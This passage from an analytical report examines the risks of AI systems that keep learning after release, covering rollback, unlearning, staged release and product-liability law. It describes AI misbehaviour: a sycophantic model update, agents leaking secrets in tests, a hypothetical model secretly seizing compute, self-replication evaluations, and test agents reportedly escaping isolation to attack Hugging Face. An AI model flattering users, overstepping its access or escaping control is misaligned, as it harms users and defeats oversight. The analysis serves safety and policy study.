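With 1,000 groups, a fault in one group affects at most 1,000 users, and the developer could realistically keep a full record of each group's updates. The other groups also provide a comparison. If only one group's agents start skipping backups, the cause is probably something only that group encountered.

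In practice, the groups would not be fully independent, because they would start from the same model, use the same learning method and serve people with similar habits. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, for example, memories of harmless tasks made agents based on five different models less safe. If copies that learn separately drift in the same direction, their failures are correlated even though no single update caused them. Many copies then fail together, and the developer has a different history to trace for each.

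### The price of diversity

Using several different models can limit how much fails at once, but each needs its own testing, monitoring and repairs, and some may be worse than the best one. Suppose the best model has a 0.1% chance of a serious fault each year, and that such a fault disables all one million copies. The expected number of disabled copies is 1,000 a year. If customers instead split equally between ten models whose average chance of a fault is 0.3%, one fault disables only 100,000 copies, but the expected number disabled rises to 3,000 a year.

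Accepting three times as many failures makes sense only if failures do disproportionately more harm when they happen at the same time. This is true of hospitals, because patients can go elsewhere if a tenth of hospitals lose their systems, but not if all of them do. Accepting more failures makes little sense for an app that suggests recipes, because a million bad suggestions on one night are no worse than a million spread over a year.

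In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers hired the best applicants when each used the latest model from a different company. These models had more errors in common than a random selection of models, but they were more accurate. Employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. Some variety therefore helped, but not enough to make up for using weaker models.

The simulation also showed a benefit of sharing a model. When all employers used the same one, applicants who received job offers tended to get jobs they preferred, because they could choose among several employers. This does not help applicants whom the shared model ranks too low.

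Systems that appear diverse can also fail together. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* notes that buying from several suppliers does not reduce the risk from a model that all of them use. Even models from different developers may share errors, as the Google and Writer models did. A buyer who wants the most capable model also has little reason to choose a weaker one for everyone else's benefit. Ross and colleagues say this problem may need coordination between companies.

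Before paying for a diverse set of models, a buyer can check whether two models fail on different tasks. This need not be expensive, because many models already answer the same questions for public leaderboards. Kim and colleagues recommend that the people who run leaderboards also track how often models make the same mistakes.

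## Irreversible harm: what withdrawing an update cannot undo

Rolling back an update repairs the system but does not undo what the system has already done. When OpenAI returned ChatGPT to the earlier version of GPT-4o, the flattery stopped, but anyone who had quit a job on the model's advice would still have been out of work. *MMLA* (2026), which proposes a design for AI systems that learn through memory, lists disclosures and transactions among the effects that rollback cannot automatically reverse.

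*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an AI agent's action exactly. Somebody must have a complete record of the earlier state. Whoever wants to restore it must be able to do so without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An agent's edit to a private file can meet all three conditions. An email to the wrong customer fails the last one, even if the agent deletes it from the server a minute later.

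Draft ratings on a five-class scale put 115 of 536 tools that agents can use in the least reversible class. When Sufi checked 148 of these ratings with the help of an AI model, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the tools as harder to undo. Some of the disagreement was about whether to assume that an outsider had seen the change.

### What can outlast a rollback

| Harm | What remains after a rollback | Has it happened? |
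|---|---|---|
| Injury and death | The injuries and deaths | Yes, with self-driving cars |
| Leaked secrets | Copies held by whoever received them | In tests of AI agents |
| Published weights | Copies on other people's computers | Developers publish weights routinely, but a disaster caused by a copy nobody could withdraw is a projection |
| Later models trained on faulty output | The fault, in the later models | Yes, with a harmless habit. Dangerous traits are a projection |
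| Institutions that depend on the system | Work that nobody else can do any more | Projected |

The clearest cases of irreversible harm are deaths. An Uber car killed a pedestrian, and *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) mentions a Tesla driver who died in 2016 when the car's autopilot malfunctioned. These deaths are not evidence about learning after release, because neither account attributes the death to something the car had learned on the road.

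Some leaks can be partly repaired. If an agent sends out a file of passwords, the company can change them, but it can't change a patient's medical history after a leak.

Developers lose control of a model's weights once they are published or stolen. They can release a corrected version, but people who prefer the faulty one can keep it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposals for correcting released systems because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

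A fault in a later model can usually be removed, but doing so is expensive. GPT-5.5 inherited the goblin habit, but OpenAI still controlled the model and could train another. The connection between an inherited fault and its source can be less obvious. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that practise in a world model, a program that predicts what will happen after each action. An agent may stop using the world model once training ends but keep the biases it learned there. Correcting the world model would then leave the agent unchanged.

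Dependence on a system builds up slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) suggests that once secondary schools use chatbots, it may be impossible to remove them, even if it becomes clear that students learn less. A hospital has a similar problem if it stops teaching its staff to read scans because software does it. Training new staff would take years, and patients would need their scans read in the meantime.

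### From irreversible harm to catastrophe

A death is irreversible, but O'Brien and colleagues use "catastrophe" for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. Rare harm to individuals wouldn't reach that scale in any realistic time. If an update harmed 100 people a day, it would take about 27 years to harm a million, and somebody would almost certainly notice before then.

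The argument therefore needs something that makes the harm much larger. One possibility is a fault that stops many essential services at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did for a few days. Another is harm that keeps spreading without the system. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. The developer can close the user's account, but if the design has already circulated widely, containment has failed. Repairing the model can still stop the next user.

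A third possibility is that the developer loses control of the system, for instance because it copies itself to other computers. Evaluators tested GPT-4 and Claude for this in 2023 and found that they could do many of the steps but apparently not the whole task. Current models are far more capable, so that result is weak evidence that they would fail too.

The first step in this argument, in which a model loses its refusals after harmless training, is the best documented. The later steps are projections. The user would need to get accurate help that was not available elsewhere, make the pathogen and release it, and public health measures would then have to fail.

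A small probability can still justify precautions when the harm is this large. A one-in-10,000 chance per year of a million deaths averages 100 deaths a year, while a one-in-a-million chance averages one. But nobody has the records to tell these two probabilities apart, so the argument for precautions depends on judgment much more for catastrophes than for ordinary irreversible harm.

### Harm that shows late

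The longer a fault that causes irreversible harm goes unnoticed, the more people it harms. Suppose 100 million people use a system and an update harms one in a million of them each day, or 100 people a day. If the developer notices the fault 30 days after the hundredth victim, the update will have harmed about 3,100 people by then.

If everyone gets the update at once, it harms 100 people on the first day and 3,000 more in the 30 days before the developer notices, for a total of 3,100. If only 1% of users get it, it harms one person a day. It reaches the hundredth person on day 100, and the developer notices on day 130, after it has harmed 130 people.

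The number of victims is roughly

V + r · N · L

where V is the number of victims it takes to reveal the fault, r is the daily chance of harm per user, N is the number of users with the update, and L is the lag in days. Only the second part depends on N. Without a lag, both releases harm about 100 people, and the smaller one just takes longer to do it. Staged release, which gives an update to a small share of users first, therefore helps most when harm shows late.

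| Share of users with the update | Day the developer notices | Victims with a 30-day lag | Victims with no lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31 | 3,100 | 100 |
| 10% | 40 | 400 | 100 |
| 1% | 130 | 130 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,030 | 103 | 100 |

The first stage has to last long enough for the developer to notice the fault. If the developer gives the update to 1% of users for two weeks, sees nothing wrong and then releases it to everyone, 14 people have been harmed before the full release. The hundredth person is harmed less than a day after it, and the total is again 3,100. At 1%, the developer needs 130 days to notice the fault. A product with a new checkpoint every five hours would go through 624 checkpoints in that time, so its developer can use short stages to catch faults that appear within hours, such as crashes, but not slow ones.

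Holding an update back can also do harm. Suppose the old version harms two users per million each day and the new one harms only one. Keeping 99 million people on the old version for 130 days then harms about 12,900 more people than giving them the new one. The small group that gets the update first also has to resemble everyone else, because a fault that affects only people with a rare illness may not appear in that group.

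### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and, separately, Claude Henry showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when a decision is irreversible. OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. If the owner waits and somebody discovers valuable genetic material in the forest, the owner can still protect it, which would be impossible after clearing. Waiting has this extra value only if the future is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and the owner can learn something while waiting.

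The same calculation applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model is safe, in which case publishing it is worth $10 million a year to society, and a 20% chance that it is harmful and costs society $30 million a year. The average is 0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $30 million = $2 million a year, or $4 million over two years, so a simple cost-benefit analysis favours publishing.

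Now suppose the developer can wait a year, and tests during that year will show whether the model is safe. The developer gains nothing in the first year and publishes in the second only if the tests go well. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = $8 million on average, twice as much as publishing now.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) separates two parts of this result that economists call "option value". The first is the value of the information, which is $6 million, because a developer that waited a year and then published without learning anything would average $2 million instead of $8 million. The second is the net gain from waiting, which is only $4 million, because the delay also gives up the first year's $2 million from publishing.

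Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD points out that postponing action on climate change avoids spending that might be wasted, but also allows warming that may be permanent. Similarly, a hospital that waits a year for better evidence about a diagnostic model may miss cancers that the model would have found.

### Learning before release or through it

Acemoglu and Lensman apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, a new technology can replace an old one in every sector, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back to the old one. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes, so it should adopt the technology gradually.

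They illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is on its way, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and half of the adopting sectors unable to switch back. With these figures, the estimated chance of a disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology's output grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower for a faster-growing technology because the damage grows with its capabilities, and because a short delay gives up only a small share of its long-run benefits. Companies adopt faster than this because they consider only the damage they would bear themselves.

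These times depend heavily on the chosen figures. They also depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) challenges this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only by using the technology and so learn nothing about them by waiting.

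The table shows how much this matters in the example of the published model. It compares the average value over two years, in millions of dollars, of releasing the model to everyone now and of waiting a year.

| How the developer learns whether the model is safe | If it can withdraw the model | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| From tests during the first year | Release now 10, wait 8 | Release now 4, wait 8 |
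| Only from a year of use | Release now 10, wait 2 | Release now 4, wait 2 |

Waiting is better only when tests can reveal the harm and the release is permanent. A developer that can withdraw the model gains $2 million on average in the first year and continues only if the model is safe, which brings the total to $10 million.

Gans also allows for partial release, and assumes that the chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the share of people who adopt the technology. If the release is permanent, the best choice with these figures is to give the model to two-thirds of users in the first year, which is worth about $4.7 million. The chance to learn is therefore a reason for a developer who expects more good than harm to be a little more careful. For a pessimist, it can be a reason to release the model to some users. If a harmful model cost $45 million a year instead of $30 million,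 releasing the model would lose money on average, and a developer who couldn't learn from the release should never go ahead. With learning by doing, a release to 44% of users is worth about $0.8 million, because the developer may find that the model is safe enough for everyone.

The case for speed rests on a weak assumption, that learning grows in proportion to adoption. A developer with 100 million users can often learn a great deal from a million of them. If a release to that 1% revealed the truth within the year, it would be worth $7.96 million, almost as much as waiting for perfect tests, even if those users could never give the model up.

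A small release cannot reveal some harms. Gans points out that laboratory tests can find only the direct effects of AI, not what happens after everyone has adjusted to it. If one school in a hundred uses a chatbot, a researcher can measure whether its students learn less, but not how exams, teacher training and university admissions would change if every school used one. Gans is right that only wide adoption can teach us much about these changes. But they are also the hardest to reverse, and in his own model, optimists should adopt more slowly when adoption is irreversible.

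Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early use may help people learn about a technology, and suggest trying it in a few sectors first. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a similar compromise in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A regulator would either allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to allow public release. For most updates, this approach is better supported than either a general delay or a rapid full release.

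### Rollback in practice

Rollback is simple only if the system has stored no data and taken no actions since the update. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure in advance. A developer may need the earlier instructions and settings, the matching versions of every tool, and a copy of the agent's memory from before the update. If the developer restores the model but not the memory, the old model will read whatever the faulty one wrote.

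Restoring a saved state can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else change the same file, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the original file erased the other person's work every time. Merging the versions kept that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they overlapped. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also deleted a row someone else had since added.

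A restored agent can even repeat the harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes an agent that is rolled back to a point before it made a payment. The agent doesn't remember paying, so it writes another request, and because this one is slightly different, the bank treats it as a new payment. To prevent this, the developer needs a separate record of irreversible actions that survives the rollback. Of the 435 works in the survey, only 27 offer any way to roll back.

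Rollback can't undo effects outside the system, but a developer can put a check before irreversible actions. *MMLA* proposes that a new version should only suggest such actions, while an independent program decides whether to carry them out. Waghmare and Sufi applied a related check to records of 2,158 earlier test runs to see when it would have asked for a person's approval. In 29 runs, they could link an attacker's success to a particular action, and the check would have asked before that action every time. A simpler rule, which asked before any action that changed something, would have caught 18. The check caught the other 11 because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

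Even in runs without an attack, the check would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run, about as often as the simpler rule. People who have to approve that many harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

### Restricted use and withdrawal

A developer that finds a fault can often restrict the system instead of withdrawing it. O'Brien and colleagues list limits on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, with complete shutdown as the last resort. In the pathogen example, the developer could add a filter that blocks the genetic sequences of viruses. If a system is producing misinformation, limiting the number of requests would slow the harm while engineers look for the cause.

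Some of these limits have to work automatically. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour, too little time for people to meet and decide on a response. But an automatic limit that reacts to every small anomaly will interrupt the service needlessly, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest mild responses at low thresholds and shutdown only at high ones.

Restricting or withdrawing a model can also hurt people. If a hospital or an emergency service relies on the model, switching it off without a replacement could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that these customers keep a simpler system ready and that the developer warn them before acting.

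### Removing what a model has learned

Unlearning is an attempt to remove harmful or private material from a model without restoring an earlier checkpoint. Developers train the model further so that it behaves as if it had never seen the material. Recent experiments show that the material often comes back.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They used three methods to make it forget ten of the authors, then trained it on harmless questions that did not contain the forgotten answers. Some were about other facts about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Others were about the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions.

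Training on similarly worded questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors, whichever unlearning method the researchers had used. With one method, a few training steps on the similarly worded questions restored names, while the questions about the same authors restored none. This seems to happen because training on sentences with the same form changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten ones. In another test, training on meaningless filler text restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as training on text about the books did.

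This is a particular problem for systems that learn from use. Suppose a company makes its customer-service model forget one customer's address. The model then keeps training on thousands of conversations in which other customers give their addresses in much the same words. The company is unintentionally giving the model the kind of training that restored the authors' names.

Material removed from a model can return without further training. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) found that models that seemed to have forgotten something when asked single questions often recovered it during a conversation, for example when asked to correct themselves. Stronger unlearning looked more reliable, but often made the models' behaviour rigid instead of erasing the knowledge.

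Newer unlearning methods are more robust. Yoon and colleagues made forgotten names return far less often by rewording the material in many ways before unlearning it. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method resisted a prompting attack that recovered removed knowledge from a model treated with an older method. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) presents a method for models that will continue to train. The method gives the treated model and an untouched copy the same later update, then trains the treated model to match the copy on everything it should still know.

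These results suggest that unlearning may work, but a developer can't yet rely on it much. Most of the tests concern facts, which are easy to check, whereas a habit such as skipping backups is harder to test because it has no single right answer to look for. The developer also has to know what to remove, and it may not know if it couldn't trace the fault to particular data.

Another approach is to keep new lessons out of the original weights. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) argues for storing learned behaviour in separate parts that a developer can attach and detach. Removing a part then returns the model exactly to its earlier state, without retraining. But if each part contains a month of lessons, the developer has to discard all of that month's lessons to remove one bad one.

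### Why developers hesitate to withdraw a model

Even when withdrawing an update would work, it can hurt the developer's business. O'Brien and colleagues explain that a developer may break its customers' products, damage its reputation and owe refunds under contracts that promise a reliable service. Customers may switch to a competitor during the interruption and never return. If the competitor's model has the same fault and stays on the market, the more careful company loses money and the public gains little protection.

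These pressures grow with time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it was producing offensive messages, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few businesses could have come to depend on either in that time. If a fault takes 130 days to notice, customers have had four months to build the system into their work, so the harms that take longest to appear will also be the most expensive for a developer to stop.

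O'Brien and colleagues base this account on reasoning and product recalls in other industries, not on a count of how often AI companies have delayed a withdrawal. They propose contracts that allow a developer to restrict a model in an emergency, backup systems for important customers, and agreements between companies to act together when a fault affects all of their models.

When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, it could go back to an earlier version. Withdrawing a model is harder if the earlier versions may have the same fault. In one scenario imagined by O'Brien and colleagues, a model secretly takes over computing power meant for other users. Its developer shuts it down, and customers have no model until the developer has tested the older ones for the same behaviour.

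## Who is responsible for harm that nobody foresaw

Even after a developer corrects or withdraws a faulty system, somebody has to bear the cost of the harm it has done. If the developer or a user was careless, the law can make them pay. It is less clear who should pay if everyone was careful but the system learned something harmful after release.

### The responsibility gap

Perhaps nobody is responsible in such a case, as Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

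1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. When a machine learns in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. So neither of them can justly be held responsible for what it does.

With ordinary products, either the maker or the owner can usually foresee the harm. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. But suppose a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. The maker never programmed it to gallop and the parents only switched it on, so probably neither of them foresaw the harm.

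Matthias thinks the problem would remain even with better engineering. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its mistakes do not show that anybody was careless. He also thinks society needs such machines, because fixed programs can't handle tasks such as automated diagnosis.

One reply is that the maker of an unpredictable machine chooses to release it and can be held responsible for that choice. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote about a lift that learns from traffic in its building. He writes that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. Makers can usually choose how much a machine may learn, however, which weakens that defence. The maker of the robot pet, for example, could have let it learn new ways of walking and still limited its speed indoors.

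The first premise also asks for too much if it requires people to foresee the exact event. A drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, but he knows he is putting people in danger. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because knowing that 97% of lifts work well doesn't guarantee against an error. But a maker can be responsible for exposing people to a known risk even if it could not have prevented the particular error.

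What people can foresee also changes. Before 2025, few developers would have expected training on insecure code to make a model recommend violence. Now that Jan Betley and colleagues have published that result, a developer can hardly call it unforeseeable. Each such discovery leaves fewer later harms that nobody could have foreseen, but it doesn't help the people already harmed.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law often separates being to blame from having to pay. An employer, for instance, usually has to pay for an employee's careless mistake at work even if the employer did nothing wrong.

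These replies leave a much smaller gap. If a new kind of harm occurs despite everyone's reasonable precautions, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Matthias compares this to a technician losing a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm, a loss that society accepts. But when a machine injures someone, the loss stays with the injured person unless a legal rule moves it to somebody else.

### Negligence, defects and strict liability

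Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, by John Villasenor, uses the example of a medical scanner to show how existing American law could shift the loss. The scanner's software looks for abnormalities in MRI images and keeps learning after hospitals buy it.

To win a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger and that this caused the harm. If diagnostic software is unreliable on low-resolution images and the maker doesn't tell hospitals, a misdiagnosed patient could claim that the maker was negligent and failed to warn.

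The case is harder if the scanner gets better at finding some abnormalities and worse at finding others. Suppose it examines 900 patients with tumours and 100 with bleeding in the brain each year.

| | Tumours found | Bleeds found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 810 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 890 |
| A year later | 864 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 924 |

The scanner now finds 34 more abnormalities a year but misses 20 more bleeds. A patient with a missed bleed could claim that the design was defective, because the maker should have prevented the software from improving at one task by getting worse at another. American courts often ask whether a different design would have avoided the harm without making the product much less useful or much more expensive. The patient's case is strong if the maker could have rejected any update that lowered the score for bleeds and still kept most of the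 gain on tumours, but weaker if the scanner could improve on tumours only by getting worse at bleeds.

Under strict liability, the victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness or find where in design or manufacture the fault arose.

Proving that learning caused a particular patient's harm can be difficult even with good statistics. For example, a scanner might now miss 40 bleeds a year, 20 of which it would also have missed at release. If learning never helped it find a bleed, the chance that learning caused a given patient's missed diagnosis is 20/40, or 50%. Civil courts in the United States usually require more than 50%, so all 40 patients would lose, and the maker would pay nothing for the 20 misses that learning caused. If the scanner missed 42 bleeds, the chance would be 22/42, or 52%. All 42 patients could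 then win, and the maker would pay for 20 misses that learning did not cause.

Courts could avoid this jump by awarding each patient a share of the loss equal to the probability, here about half. If the maker has kept the original version of the software, applying the rerun test to each patient's scan is better.

Villasenor expects companies to blame the AI itself, the data it learned from or the people who used it, and thinks that these excuses should usually fail. A company that advertises learning as a benefit, and charges for it, should also accept the risk and anticipate the data that ordinary use will produce. Users should be responsible if they clearly misuse a system, but not if normal use happens to teach it something harmful. This is a persuasive account of how courts should decide, but Villasenor concedes that the case law will take many years to develop.

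### Deterrence and the limits of a developer's assets

Liability is also supposed to make companies careful. Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, argues that this may fail when AI develops in ways its designers did not intend. The people and companies responsible may be "judgment-proof", or unable to pay what a court orders. They would then take too little care because they expect to escape part of the cost.

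Kovac cites a formula by the economist Steven Shavell. A company that would have to pay for all the harm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) · h

where p(x) is the chance of harm at that level of care and h is the size of the harm. If the company's assets, y, are smaller than h, it can't lose more than it has, so it minimises x + p(x) · y instead.

Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage, and its chance is 0.1/(1 + x), where x is what the company spends on prevention, in millions of dollars. The chance is 10% if the company spends nothing and falls as it spends more. The table shows the spending that minimizes total expected cost for each of three companies that expect to pay different amounts if the accident happens.

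| Expected payment after an accident | Spending on care | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $9 million | 1% |
| $250 million | $4 million | 2% |
| $40 million | $1 million | 5% |

A company may expect to pay only $250 million because that is all it owns. But a rich company could make the same choice if it thought victims could prove their case only a quarter of the time. Untraceable faults therefore weaken deterrence in the same way as a lack of money. Courts could in principle correct for this by quadrupling awards in successful cases, but only if the company could pay them.

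Whether a company is liable for unforeseeable harm depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, it may escape liability by persuading a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and Rane argues that this gives it a reason not to look for dangers. Under strict liability, it pays whether or not it looked, so finding a fault early saves it money. Strict liability can also make the company release updates more slowly or pay for research, though it can't make the company test for something nobody has thought of.

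Kovac's argument is strongest for small companies, individual users and disasters, because a large developer can pay for most ordinary accidents. The argument is theoretical, and the formula assumes that companies calculate their risks much better than developers of learning systems can. Kovac also acknowledges that too much liability can discourage useful innovation.

Insurance helps victims but doesn't fully restore the incentive, because insurers that can't observe how careful companies are can't charge careless ones more. Kovac concludes that safety regulation before harm occurs is the better answer. He also rejects making AI systems legal persons. A system legally responsible for its own actions would have no money to pay victims unless somebody gave it some.

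### The European Union's new rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products first sold or used in the EU after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes companies liable for defects even without proof of carelessness, and its Article 4 includes software among products. The directive's recitals, or introductory paragraphs, explain that software counts even if the customer only reaches it over the internet.

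Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider how any ability to learn after release affects the product. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The directive's position is therefore close to the reply to Matthias that a maker can be held responsible for choosing to release an unpredictable machine.

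Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), control includes the ability to supply updates. The maker of the scanner therefore couldn't avoid liability by showing that the software was good at finding bleeds when the hospital bought it.

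If continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, Recital 40 treats the system as coming onto the market when the modification happens. The ten-year period for bringing claims then starts again. Such a modification could also bring a scanner sold in 2025 under the new rules, although courts have yet to decide such a case. Changes that a provider planned and documented under the AI Act may not count as substantial, but Article 11(2) still makes the provider liable if those changes cause a defect.

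Under Article 9, a patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court has to limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. But Article 9 covers only evidence that the company has, so it is of little use if the company never kept logs.

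**Presumptions.** Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the victim but makes it lighter. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence it should;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, which according to the recitals include rules that require it to keep logs; or
- it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

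If the product was defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court must also presume that one caused the other.

Article 10(4) is the most important provision for learning systems. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the court will then presume it. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The patients with a 50% chance that learning caused their missed diagnosis might therefore win, depending on what national courts accept as "likely". The manufacturer can still try to disprove what the court has presumed.

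**Undiscoverable defects.** Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, even if the manufacturer lacked it, so a developer can't use this defence merely because it never ran an available test.

It is less clear when the knowledge has to exist. Article 11 refers to the time of release or the period in which the manufacturer controlled the product, but recital 52 mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, a developer that can still update its system has to keep up with new research. If courts accept knowledge at release as enough, the defence will protect developers from liability for much of what their systems learn later.

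Member states may also abolish this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. If the same undiscoverable fault injured a patient in each country, the Finnish patient could receive compensation and the German patient might not.

All 27 states must adopt the directive by 9 December 2026. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken early steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. Some states may have acted since. If a state misses the deadline, victims generally can't use the directive directly against a private company and must rely on existing national law.

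The biggest limitation is that only some kinds of harm count. Article 6 covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and recital 24 excludes discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses. A job applicant whom a hiring tool rejects because of age would have to rely on other laws.

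ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The EU proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over reviving such rules.

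### When users change the system

Responsibility is harder to assign when control over a system passes from its developer to its users. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the example of a developer that takes effective precautions to stop its model from discriminating by race. Another company then retrains the model for insurance. An insurance agent uses it for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients.

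The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer knows much more about how models go wrong but may never see what this copy has learned. The insurance software company is somewhere in between. Today the companies that shape a model's abilities usually also understand it best, which makes them obvious targets for regulation. Wilf-Townsend worries that continual learning will separate control from expertise and make it harder to hold developers liable.

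One way to divide the cost is to ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Suppose 10,000 agents use the tool. If each paid an expert $5,000 to check it for discrimination, they would spend $50 million in total. The software company could build an automatic test for $1 million, or $100 per agent. But the test needs the agents' records of how the tool treated their clients, which the company may have no right to see. So it makes sense for the company to supply the test and for each agent to run it. A company that supplied no test would then be liable, and so would an agent who ignored a bad result.

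The EU's directive would not help the clients, because it does not cover discrimination. If a similar tool learned to give dangerous medical advice, injured patients could probably claim against both companies. The company that sold the tool under its own name would count as a manufacturer, and Article 12 lets victims recover the full amount from either company if both are liable.

The person using the tool would probably not count as a manufacturer. Article 8(2) treats someone as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service. A developer that builds a system to learn from its users has arguably consented to the resulting changes, so they remain within its control. This supports Villasenor's view that companies shouldn't be able to blame ordinary users.

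Users who deliberately teach a model to break the law have a much weaker excuse. But they may be hard to identify, and few individuals could pay for serious harm. Making only the user liable would then leave victims without compensation, while a developer that made it easy to change the model in this way would pay nothing.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A court in San Francisco may soon have to consider how much a developer must foresee. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700.

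The agents ran on experimental models, not on a released product that had learned from its users. But the dispute, like Matthias's argument, raises the question of whether a developer can be responsible for a particular act that it didn't plan or expect.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive actions to complete a task, yet tested them without proper oversight in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company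 had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards, published detailed technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

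This reply may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But if every major lab knows that agents sometimes behave this way, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that nobody could have foreseen it. California still has to prove which precautions would have prevented the attack and what OpenAI knew before July, since the company could have known that agents sometimes disobey without knowing that hundreds of them would attack another company.

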